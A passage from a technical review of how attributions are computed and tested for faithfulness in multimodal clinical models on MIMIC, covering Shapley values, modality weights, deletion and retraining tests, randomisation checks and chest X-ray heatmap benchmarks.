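Suppose a model receives an X-ray showing a white patch and a note that mentions a fever, and each is much more worrying when the other is present. The note alone raises the predicted risk by 0.2, the X-ray alone by 0.1, and the two together by 0.7. Removing the note lowers the increase from 0.7 to 0.1, so leave-one-out gives the note 0.6. It likewise gives the X-ray 0.5. These contributions sum to 1.1 rather than 0.7 because leave-one-out counts the joint effect of 0.4 twice. The Shapley value of the note is the average of its contributions when it is added first (0.2) and second (0.6), which is 0.4. The X-ray gets 0.3, so the two values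 sum to 0.7.

If the note is instead the radiologist's report on that same X-ray, the note and the image are redundant, like the repeated "effusion" in the occlusion example. The note or the image alone adds 0.6, and both together also add 0.6, so leave-one-out gives each zero and Shapley values give each 0.3. This redundancy is probably common in MIMIC-IV, where the only notes are radiology reports and discharge summaries.

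| Situation | Note alone | X-ray alone | Both | Leave-one-out (note, X-ray) | Shapley (note, X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each strengthens the other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| The report repeats the X-ray | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| The two have unrelated findings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

In the bottom row, the Shapley values are the same for a report that repeats the X-ray and for a note with unrelated findings, even though losing the X-ray would make no difference in the first case and would halve the added risk in the second. Shapley values take account of interactions that occlusion misses, and *ISeeU* (2019), which presents a mortality model for MIMIC-III, recommends them for this reason. But they divide each interaction among the parts, so the scores don't show it. *SHAPE* (2022) therefore adds a separate score for cooperation between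 modalities. With only two or three modalities, publishing the output for every combination seems better still.

### What each kind of data is worth

The numbers above show how much the notes, images and measurements each contributed to one patient's predicted risk. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much each contributes to a model's accuracy over many patients.

Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) carried out the largest exercise of this kind on MIMIC-IV. Their paper, *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, presented a system called HAIM (Holistic AI in Medicine). They converted 11 sources of data into embeddings and trained a separate set of decision trees on every possible combination of sources. With 12 prediction tasks (ten chest findings, discharge within 48 hours and death within 48 hours), this came to 14,324 models.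 They computed Shapley values from the AUROCs, counting a model with no data as 0.5. For instance, if a model with only X-rays had an AUROC of 0.80, one with only measurements 0.70 and one with both 0.84, the X-rays would get 0.22 and the measurements 0.12, which add up to the 0.34 by which the combined model beats chance.

Images contributed most to predicting the chest findings, and measurements over time contributed most to predicting death and discharge. Every modality contributed positively to every task, but with diminishing returns, which Soenksen and colleagues attribute to redundancy.

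Some of the images' lead comes from the study's design. The labels for chest findings came from radiology reports, so the team rightly withheld those reports from the models for these tasks, which removed the strongest alternative to the images. The image network had also already been trained to recognise chest findings in the CheXpert dataset. The decision trees received its probabilities for 18 findings, and the measurements as summary statistics such as means and slopes. A modality's value therefore depends on how well its encoder works as well as on the data. Soenksen and colleagues similarly suggest replacing the encoder if a modality's Shapley value is small or negative.

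These values can help a hospital decide which data to connect to a new system. They can't explain a single patient's prediction, because they compare thousands of separately trained models, and they are averages. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) makes this objection using data on Alzheimer's disease, where how relevant a modality is depends strongly on the patient's characteristics.

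This distinction matters when researchers use such values to test other explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) uses Shapley values of a model's performance as the true importance of each kind of scan, then checks whether heatmaps divide their positive scores among the scans in similar proportions. A heatmap that correctly described an unusual patient could do badly on this test.

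### Measuring use without measuring accuracy

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives another reason not to use accuracy to measure each input's contribution. Suppose a model misreads an image and gives the wrong answer, but also gives the wrong answer without the image. The accuracy is zero both times, so the image appears to have had no influence, although it may have caused the error. A hospital investigating the mistake could therefore overlook the image's role.

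MM-SHAP uses the model's output instead. It computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every piece of text and every patch of the image, drops the signs, and adds up each modality:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on everyday photographs and sentences, not medical data. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and they found that it depended on the model. On a benchmark of captions with one altered detail, text contributed an average of 51% in CLIP, 42% in LXMERT, and between 56% and 62% in four versions of ALBEF. The text share hardly changed when accuracy did. LXMERT's accuracy on counting fell from 69% to 43% when the test penalised a preference for small numbers, while its text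 share went from 47% to 46%.

However, dropping the signs can inflate a modality's share when its parts push the score in opposite directions. In the earlier "no effusion" report, "effusion" had a Shapley value of 0.35 and "no" had −0.25. Suppose an accompanying X-ray adds 0.3 through a single patch. The text share is 0.6/0.9, or 67%, although the report raised the score by only 0.1 and the X-ray raised it by 0.3. If the analyst treats "no effusion" as one part, the text share for the same model and patient falls to 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

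Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by cutting each image into about as many patches as there are words in the text, which would be difficult with hospital records. Their method also runs the model $2p + 1$ times for an input with $p$ parts, or about 80 times for a photograph with a caption. On Bakumenko and colleagues' longest notes, which have 8,192 tokens, it would take more than 16,000 runs per patient.

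### Do learned weights agree with attributions?

Some models contain a weight for each modality, but that weight may not measure the modality's importance. *PiCME* (Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared such weights with integrated gradients on MIMIC data, using five inputs and counting discharge summaries and radiology reports separately.

Their weights come from contrastive learning, a form of training that brings the embeddings of one patient's data closer together and moves those of different patients apart. Each modality $i$ has a loss $L_i$, which is low when its embedding matches the average of the patient's other embeddings. Training minimises a weighted sum,

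$$L = \sum_i \lambda_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

and adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$ along with the encoders. The table compares the weights with each modality's share of the integrated gradients.

| Modality | Learned weight | Attribution, death in hospital | Attribution, 25 diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.336 |
| Radiology reports | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.122 |
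| Demographics | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| X-rays | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.207 |
| Measurements over time | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

The order is the same for death in hospital, but for the diagnosis groups, radiology reports drop from second to fourth. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the attributions agree with the learned weights.

I would expect the weights to measure something else, namely how easily a modality matches the others.

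Training can lower the total loss by shifting weight towards modalities that already have a low loss. The formula has no term for death or diagnosis. The two kinds of text matched each other best, probably because they use the same type of encoder, and the measurements matched worst.

The measurements come last on every score, but they made a large difference to some of the models. When the team trained all the encoders directly to predict death, the AUROC was 0.732 with all five inputs and 0.669 without the measurements. It was 0.710 without demographics and 0.730 without the X-rays. Results varied by about 0.03 between random starts, and only leaving out the measurements had an effect larger than that. The two kinds of text received just over half of the attribution for death, but a model with only those two inputs had an AUROC of 0.587.

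The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the attributions appear to come from the classifier built on the contrastive embeddings, not from the directly trained models. In the contrastive version, adding the measurements lowered the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.614. A low attribution for the measurements may therefore be correct for that classifier but a poor guide to the directly trained models. If the attributions do come from that classifier, they rely on the same embeddings as the weights, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent results.

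Golovanevsky and colleagues also built a network that scales each modality by its learned weight, and it reached 0.769 with all five inputs. This network predicts better than the directly trained one, but it also uses a different fusion step, so the gain isn't proof that the weights measure importance accurately.

### A final step that simply adds

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by making the last step a sum. The logistic regression in the MIMIC-III model of Bakumenko and colleagues does this. The software converts the probability from each network to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and rescales the result to get $z_V$ for the measurements and $z_N$ for the notes. The regression then adds them with learned weights:

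$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_V z_V + w_N z_N, \qquad c_i = w_i z_i, \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{|c_i|}{|c_V| + |c_N|}$$

The rescaling sets $z$ to zero for an average patient, so each contribution $c_i$ is relative to that patient. Since the formula has no interaction term, leave-one-out and Shapley values both equal $c_i$, provided that an absent input is replaced by its average.

The median share was 0.37 for the notes and 0.63 for the measurements, so the measurements usually moved a patient's score further from the average. But a model using only the notes did better than one using only the measurements, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.855. Removing the notes also reduced the system's performance slightly more than removing the measurements. AUPRC, which is based on the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.565 to 0.456 without the notes and to 0.473 without the measurements.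 The notes therefore contributed at least as much to the system's accuracy, though a doctor who sees "measurements 63%" may well think the measurements are the better evidence.

Overlap between the notes and the measurements also makes the weights harder to interpret. For example, the word "hypotensive" in a note repeats the low blood pressure on the chart. When two inputs carry much of the same information, a regression can often divide the weight between them in several ways with almost the same accuracy. The contributions are exact for the regression the team fitted, but another regression that is about as accurate might give different ones.

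The shares also don't show when the measurements and notes push the predicted risk in opposite directions. If the measurements contribute 1.2 and the notes −0.8, the shares are 60% and 40%, just as they would be if both had raised the risk. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore label each case by whether each of the two networks puts the risk above or below one half. The networks disagreed on 16% of the test patients, and 28% of those patients died, compared with 4% of those whom both networks rated low. A doctor would have good reason to look at the details of these disagreements.

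In 360 of the 394 disagreements, the high-risk prediction came from the notes. The notes network overestimated risk before the team corrected its probabilities, and the labels appear to use the uncorrected ones. Some of these disagreements are therefore probably due to that overestimation and not to a real difference between the notes and the chart.

### Ten routes to a prediction

Hooman and colleagues designed their MIMIC-IV model to keep the interactions that such a sum leaves out while still showing where the evidence came from. It sends information along ten routes. Three carry one modality each, six carry ordered pairs, and one combines all three modalities. Order matters in a pair because the network starts with one modality and updates it with information from the other, so "X-ray updated by notes" and "notes updated by X-ray" are separate routes.

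For patient $p$ and outcome $c$, the model combines the routes as follows:

$$d_{p,c} = \sum_{r=1}^{10} R_{p,r,c}\,\alpha_{p,r}\,\tilde{e}_r$$

Here $\tilde{e}_r$ is a list of numbers representing the content of route $r$. The activation $\alpha_{p,r}$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the route is switched on for this patient. The coefficient $R_{p,r,c}$ is the route's weight for this outcome, and the ten coefficients sum to 1. The model makes its prediction from the combined list $d_{p,c}$.

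Hooman and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by $R$ and call the product the effective contribution of a route. On average, the three-way route had the highest weight. The model gave more weight to X-rays and to notes updated by X-rays when predicting lung disease, and relied more on the measurements for metabolic diagnoses such as diabetes, which makes medical sense. The weights also affect accuracy. The AUROC for death fell from 0.80 to 0.71 in a version without activations and to 0.72 in one without coefficients.

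But the product $\alpha R$ leaves out the size of $\tilde{e}_r$. Suppose one route has a weight of 0.4 and a content vector of length 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.2 to the sum and the second adds one of length 0.5, so the route with a quarter of the weight has more than twice the effect on $d$. Direction matters as well, because two routes can cancel each other, or a route can change $d$ in a way that the final layer ignores. If that layer is linear with weights $u_c$, the contribution of a route to the score is

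$$R_{p,r,c}\,\alpha_{p,r}\,(u_c \cdot \tilde{e}_r),$$

which can be negative, whereas the published weights can't. An analyst could compute this from the same model at almost no cost.

Even a correct contribution would measure the effect of a route rather than of a single modality. For example, the route "X-ray updated by notes" can carry information that came entirely from the notes.

### The stroke result

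To compare the weights with the model's actual reliance on each input, Hooman and colleagues switched off every route involving the X-ray, or every route involving the notes, and measured F1 for each diagnosis. The last column below shows the F1 of a model that predicts the diagnosis for every patient, calculated from the share of patients who have it.

| Diagnosis | Patients with it | All data | No X-rays | No notes | Alarm for everyone |
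|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 7% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 10% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Pneumonia | 18% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Essential hypertension | 43% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The model predicts acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke) well, although it is rare. Removing the X-rays barely affects performance on this diagnosis, but removing the notes makes the model useless for it. Yet 40% of the routing weight for this diagnosis is on "X-ray updated by notes". Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which certain keywords in the notes happen to correlate with signals in the images.

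The fall from 0.61 to 0.12 is good evidence that the model depends on the notes, but it doesn't show that this dependence is unsound. A chest X-ray does not show the brain, so it should add little to a model for detecting strokes. Without discharge summaries, the model's notes are all radiology reports, which cover CT and MRI scans of the head as well as chest X-rays. A report that describes a fresh area of dead brain tissue is about the best evidence of a stroke that the record could contain.

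This explanation also fits the routing weights. The route "X-ray updated by notes" could be carrying head scan findings in the notes. Without the X-rays, that route is unavailable, the weight moves to the notes, and the F1 stays at 0.60.

One remaining concern is that a model finding the diagnosis in a radiologist's report gives doctors no new information. The team left out discharge summaries for much the same reason. Another concern is that the model might predict stroke merely because somebody ordered a head scan, which would be a real shortcut. If it also gives a high probability of stroke to patients whose head scans were normal, that suspicion is justified.

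The unchanged F1 of 0.61 for essential hypertension is only slightly above the 0.60 that flagging every patient would score, so the model may be flagging nearly everyone whatever data it has. Hooman and colleagues instead interpret the unchanged F1 as a sign that the model relies mainly on the measurements.

### Masking a trained model is not the same as training without a modality

The same team also tested predictions of death with different modalities switched off. The AUROC was 0.76 with measurements alone, 0.74 with measurements and notes, 0.70 with measurements and X-rays, and 0.80 with all three. The spreads were about 0.02, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.74 could be due to chance, but the drop to 0.70 is less likely to be.

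Adding the X-rays to the measurements lowers the AUROC by 0.06, but adding them to the measurements and notes raises it by 0.06. Either the X-rays make predictions worse without the notes and better with them, or the changes in AUROC reflect something besides the information in the X-rays.

The more likely explanation is that the model trained only on patients with all three modalities. When the researchers switch off some routes, the model rescales the remaining weights without retraining, and its final layer receives combinations that were absent from training. A model trained from the start on measurements and notes could learn to ignore unhelpful notes, so it should rarely do much worse than one trained on measurements alone. HAIM avoids the problem by training a new model for every combination, but its results then no longer describe any single model. Masking is the relevant test for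 a hospital that plans to use this exact model when an X-ray is missing, but it is a much less reliable measure of how useful X-rays are.

Shapley values would average over these contradictory effects, but the published results don't include one of the eight combinations needed to calculate them, notes and X-rays without measurements. Hooman and colleagues kept the measurements in every pair they tested because every intensive care unit has them, which is reasonable for testing robustness.

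### Credit for data that nobody collected

Many patients' records lack a modality, so the software has to substitute something for it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examined how much credit an explanation gives to such substitutes. The data came from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment in an Alzheimer's study, not from MIMIC. All had complete records, so Kamalov could hide up to four expensive modalities, compute a Shapley value for each modality, and restore the hidden data to see how the prediction changed.

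Under five ways of handling missing data, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to modalities the model had not received. With four modalities hidden, this share rose to 28–45%. Telling the model explicitly which data were missing gave the lowest values, but some attribution still went to missing modalities under every method.

Kamalov calls credit given to a missing modality "phantom attribution" and argues that a faithful explanation would give it none. That is too strict in some cases, because a substitute value is still an input, and if it changes the output, an attribution that credits it describes the model correctly. Kamalov found that the amount of credit also depends on the reference value. If an analyst uses the same fixed value to fill a gap and to represent "absent" in the Shapley calculation, a missing scan gets exactly zero credit by construction.

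Showing a doctor "brain scan: 15%" is misleading when the patient never had a brain scan. The display should mark the scan as missing and separately describe any effect of the value used in its place. The same applies when a MIMIC model fills in a missing X-ray.

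## How is an explanation tested for faithfulness?

If an attribution ranks "pneumonia" first in a note, removing that word should change the model's prediction more than removing "the". Researchers check what an attribution implies about the model's behavior by changing the input, the training data or the model itself, then rerunning the model or the explanation method.

### Deletion and insertion

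In a deletion test, the researcher removes the $k$ highest-ranked parts of the input and reruns the model. A companion test keeps only those parts. The usual scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only the top } k)$$

Suppose a model predicts a 0.60 probability of death from a nursing note. The probability falls to 0.35 without the five highest-ranked words, and to 0.55 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.25 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the second, 0.05 (lower is better). Many papers repeat the deletion for several values of $k$, the number of words deleted, and average the drops into one score, the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). An insertion test starts from a fully masked note and restores the words in order of rank, so the prediction recovers quickly if the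 ranking is good.

A drop of 0.25 means little without a control, because removing any five words might do the same. If removing five random words lowers the probability by only 0.02, the top-ranked words matter more than most. But this is a weak test, because many of the random words are ones like "was". A medical student who had never seen the model could underline the diseases in the note, and removing those words would probably also lower the probability more than removing random ones. Removing random medical terms would be a stricter control.

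These scores use only the ranking of the words. A method that spreads credit evenly across words can therefore score badly because a little noise changes the ranking, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found with general text. Checking the sizes of the attributions is harder. One measure compares their sum with the change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods with completeness, such as integrated gradients, pass it by design.

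A one-sided explanation can also score well on sufficiency. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested three attribution methods on short clinical triage cases. For all three, the top words alone gave a higher probability than the full text, so sufficiency was negative, between −0.096 and −0.124. The paper attributes this to filler and distracting sentences, which lowered the model's certainty. In a real note, reassuring findings could have the same effect, and an explanation that left them all out would get an excellent score.

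Opposite effects cause another problem. Suppose removing one measurement lowers a patient's risk by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. An explanation that correctly ranks these two first gets a comprehensiveness of zero, while one that picks two minor measurements worth 0.05 each gets 0.10. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, therefore remove the inputs one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and add up the size of every change:

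$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the input without its top $k$ parts, and CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. $F$ lists the probabilities of both death and survival, so each change counts twice. The two explanations therefore now score 1.2 and 0.2.

On a MIMIC-III mortality model, comprehensiveness and CPD favored different methods. ContraLSP, which learns a mask over the measurements, had the second-highest comprehensiveness of 14 methods but the lowest CPD. CPD is also flawed because it counts every jump in the output, including any that occur only because the model handles damaged inputs erratically. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating positive and negative inputs.

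Many papers measure the fall in AUROC instead of the change in the model's output. AUROC depends on the correct labels, so the result partly reflects the data. If a model relies on a misleading cue, deleting the cue can improve its AUROC, and an explanation that correctly identified the cue would appear to fail.

### The objection that masked inputs look like nothing in training

A model trained on complete notes was not trained on notes with 15 blanks, so the blanks themselves may change its output, whichever words they replaced.

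The random control partly addresses this objection because it leaves the same number of blanks, but those blanks may not be equally unusual. For example, a zero is much stranger as a heart rate than as a flag that marks a missing test.

Another reply is to use realistic replacements. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare three options for measurements in MIMIC: deleting the measurement, replacing it with the training-set median, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest observed value in time. They prefer the last because it comes closest to a record that could exist. But it can understate how much the model relies on a lasting abnormality. If a patient's heart rate has been about 120 for six hours, replacing one reading with its neighbour changes almost nothing, even if the model relies heavily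 on the fast heart rate.

The choice of replacement can also affect which method scores best. When Jang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the MIMIC-III measurements with zeros, their own method beat GradSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, on CPD (0.597 to 0.522). When they used averages instead, both methods scored 0.250.

The most direct solution is to retrain the model on masked data, so that its training includes blanks, a method called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher masks the 10% of words that the explanation ranks highest in every note, trains a new model, and compares its performance with that of a model trained on randomly masked notes. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that repetition undermines this test. If a note mentions diabetes twice and the explanation ranks only one mention highly, the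 new model can use the other. Their recursive version recomputes the attributions after each round of masking, so the second mention should soon rank highly and be masked too. On MIMIC-III notes about diabetes, masking by plain gradients lowered performance more than random masking did, but only in the recursive version.

A drawback of retraining is that the test no longer involves the original model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates a type of model rather than one particular trained network. The masks can also reveal the patient's outcome. Suppose the attributions lead the researcher to mask "septic" in the notes of patients who died but not in those of survivors. The new model can then learn that a visible "septic" means survival. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

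A hospital usually wants to know about the one model it has installed. For that, replacing inputs with realistic values and using a random control seems more useful than retraining, though this method has flaws.

### A deletion test on MIMIC-III notes and vital signs

In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The models combined 17 variables measured over time, fixed facts such as age, and either nursing notes or admission notes. The team assembled the admission notes from parts of the discharge summary, such as the patient's main complaint and medications. They computed attributions with two attention-based methods for the text and integrated gradients for the measurements.

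They then replaced the highest-ranked words with a mask, or the highest-ranked time points with zeros, and measured AUROC. (The "words" are tokens, so some are only parts of words.)

| Replaced | Number | AUROC, highest-ranked | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| Words | 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| Words | 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| Time points | 5 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| Time points | 10 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
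| Time points | 15 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

The starting scores were 0.80 for the text model and 0.83 for the combined model that supplied the time points. Masking 15 random words barely lowered the text model's score, while masking the 15 words with the highest attributions lowered it by 0.066. This is fairly clear evidence that the attributions found words the model relied on.

The results for time points are harder to interpret. Zeroing the top 15 cut AUROC by 0.245, but zeroing 15 random ones cut it by 0.198, about four fifths as much. Ravichandran and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the measurements are crucial to the model's performance. That may be true, but if the series has one time point per hour, 15 points are nearly a third of the record, while 15 words are a small part of most notes. Zeros may also disturb the model more than masked words do.

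The paper is unclear about which text model the deletion test used. The caption of the deletion results labels it as the admission-note model, with an AUROC of 0.80, but in the main results that model scores 0.74 and the nursing-note model scores 0.80. The random-masking scores of about 0.80 fit the nursing-note model better. The published figures also have no error ranges.

The same team compared the highlighted words with a human reading of 200 cases. They chose 100 in which the combined model predicted a higher risk than the measurements alone and 100 in which it predicted a lower one, so the text had probably made a difference. An annotator marked the passages that supported death or survival. The F1 score for overlap, which here combines the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked with the share of marked words that the attribution found, was very low:

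| Model | Notes | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nursing | 0.166 |
| Text and measurements, gated fusion | Admission | 0.133 |
| Text and measurements, simple fusion | Nursing | 0.124 |
| Text only | Admission | 0.075 |

Even in the top row, only 14% of the highlighted words matched the annotator's. This is partly because the annotator often marked a condition once, in a long passage, while the attributions highlighted scattered words and every repeated mention. Other highlighted words, such as "patient" or a time of day, had no obvious medical relevance.

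The only annotator was a final-year medical student, whom the paper elsewhere calls a physician. Two experienced doctors might also mark quite different passages in the same note, and nobody can say how much overlap to expect without a second annotator.

Ravichandran and colleagues also trained the measurements model without height and weight, which their medical expert said do not influence the outcome. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and its AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.38, a drop small enough that it could be chance. They suggest that changes in weight may reflect fluid balance. Height and weight are also often missing from the records, and the software fills the gaps with 170 and 81. The network may instead be using a height of exactly 170 as a sign that nobody measured the patient, which may be informative in the same way as a missing lactate result. Training a model on only whether staff took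 these measurements, without the values, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Why an explanation can pass one test and fail the other

The deletion test measures faithfulness, and overlap with the annotator measures plausibility. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on irrelevant words will therefore pass the first test and fail the second. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image, much like the text marker on the invented patient's X-ray.

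Their framework nevertheless tests plausibility before faithfulness, and a method must pass both tests before clinicians try it. Testing faithfulness first would be safer because, in their own example, testing plausibility first could discard the only explanation that reveals the flaw.

Together, the two results on MIMIC-III don't prove that the model uses different evidence from the doctor who annotated the notes. Perhaps three of the 15 highlighted words drive the prediction and the other 12 are noise. Masking all 15 would then still change the prediction much more than masking random words, and the overlap with the words the doctor marked would still be low.

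One of the mismatches concerned melena, black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. The annotator marked "no melena", but the attributions highlighted only "melena". Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the models miss negations. This is possible, although the highlighted phrases in other notes included "denies pain". The highlighting alone can't show whether the models miss negations, because an attention-based method can rank "no" low even when the word changes the output, as in the "no effusion" report.

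### Editing one clinical detail

A counterfactual edit could show whether a model uses the negation in a phrase such as "no melena". The researcher runs the model on three versions of the note, one with "no melena", one with "melena" and one without the phrase. If the first two give the same risk and the third gives a different one, the model responds to the word but ignores the negation. If all three give the same risk, melena doesn't affect the prediction for this patient. If "melena" gives a higher risk than "no melena", the model uses the "no", regardless of which words the attribution highlighted.

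Each version reads like a real note, so much of the objection to masks does not apply. However, an edit can contradict the rest of the record. A patient who is bleeding may also have a fast pulse and falling blood pressure, but a model that combines notes with measurements would receive a note about bleeding alongside normal measurements. The researcher can edit both, but then more than one detail has changed.

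An edit fairly tests the size of an attribution only for methods such as occlusion, which define a contribution as the effect of removal. Integrated gradients defines it differently, and in the "no effusion" report it gave "no" a score only half as large as the effect of removing the word. Passing an edit test shows only that the explanation was right about one detail in one note, so researchers need many edits to judge a method. Similar edits can also test explanations that language models give as written reasoning.

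### Planting a cue

With real notes, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so researchers can add a cue themselves, such as a meaningless word inserted into the notes of most patients who died. They then train a model on the altered notes and check whether the attribution ranks that word first. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the alternatives to retraining that they review.

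The researcher must first confirm that the model uses the cue, for instance by adding the word to a survivor's note and seeing whether the predicted risk jumps. If the model doesn't use the cue, an attribution that misses it may still be faithful. Jang and colleagues make the same point about fully synthetic data, where a model may not rely on the inputs that generated the labels.

A method that finds the planted word can detect a strong cue in one place. Real shortcuts are often more spread out, such as how often temperature is measured after a cardiac arrest. Madsen and colleagues add that a model can behave very differently on inputs with the cue than on those without it, so success on this test may not carry over to ordinary notes. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a word known to drive the model should not be relied on to find shortcuts.

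### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, change the model instead of the input. They compute a heatmap, replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again. If it hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. They randomise the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also randomise each layer alone while leaving the others as trained. In a second test, they shuffle the training labels, train a network until it has memorised them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

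"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether explanations change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random ones. It used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, not medical images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of pixels by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the input, which carries the image's shapes into the map.

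Adebayo and colleagues also show that some of these heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, which could look convincing to a doctor.

Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to generate random colours would also pass. Failing is stronger evidence but not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

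### Do recent tests on MIMIC agree?

In recent tests on MIMIC measurements, as in the 2024 study, attributions beat random scores under deletion but matched medical judgement only weakly. Yeo and colleagues tested explanations for five networks that predicted death in hospital, readmission and long stays on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Integrated gradients had an AOPC between 0.031 and 0.067, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random scores. To test plausibility, the team checked whether the highest attributions fell on measurements rated severe under SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. Averaged over tasks, each method's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

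The tests disagree about which method is best. Dynamask, which learns which measurements to mask, comes out ahead of integrated gradients on one score and well behind on two others:

| Test | Integrated gradients | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, comprehensiveness | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Jang and colleagues, CPD | 0.342 | 0.052 |
| Yeo and colleagues, AOPC, transformer without pretraining | 0.060 | 0.019 |

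Only the order within each row matters, because the scales differ. Both teams also included their own method in the comparison. Jang and colleagues' method ranks first on the score they invented. Yeo and colleagues' method, which groups measurements into recurring patterns, ranks first on four of their five networks. They trained the part that selects patterns to make the output change when the selected patterns are removed, which is close to training for the deletion test. To check whether this training alone explained the lead, they applied the same objective without the learned patterns, and the AOPC was only 0.038.

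Results for notes vary even more. In older tests by Madsen and colleagues, a score of 100% means that masking the top-ranked words immediately destroyed the model's performance, and 0% means that it lowered performance no more than masking random words did. With one type of recurrent network, attention scored 67% on MIMIC-III notes about diabetes and 8% on notes about anaemia. Plain gradients scored 57% and 1%, and integrated gradients 11% and 5%.

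Faithfulness scores can also change when the same model is run on different patients. Yeo and colleagues took a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III and ran it on MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards, to avoid overlap between the two datasets. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.86, and the AOPC of attention changed little, from 0.100 to 0.097, but the AOPC of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy on its own patients would not notice that these explanations had become less reliable.

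## Do heatmaps on chest X-rays show what the model used?

Researchers have mostly judged X-ray heatmaps by how well they match a radiologist's outline of the diseased region (localisation), because nobody can outline the pixels that a network used. Two papers from 2026 instead change the image and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Classifier heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) introduced CheXlocalize, the best-known localisation benchmark. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset, and another group of radiologists independently outlined the same findings. The overlap between the two sets of outlines gives a human score to compare the heatmaps with. The team tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and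 occlusion, on networks trained only on whole-image labels.

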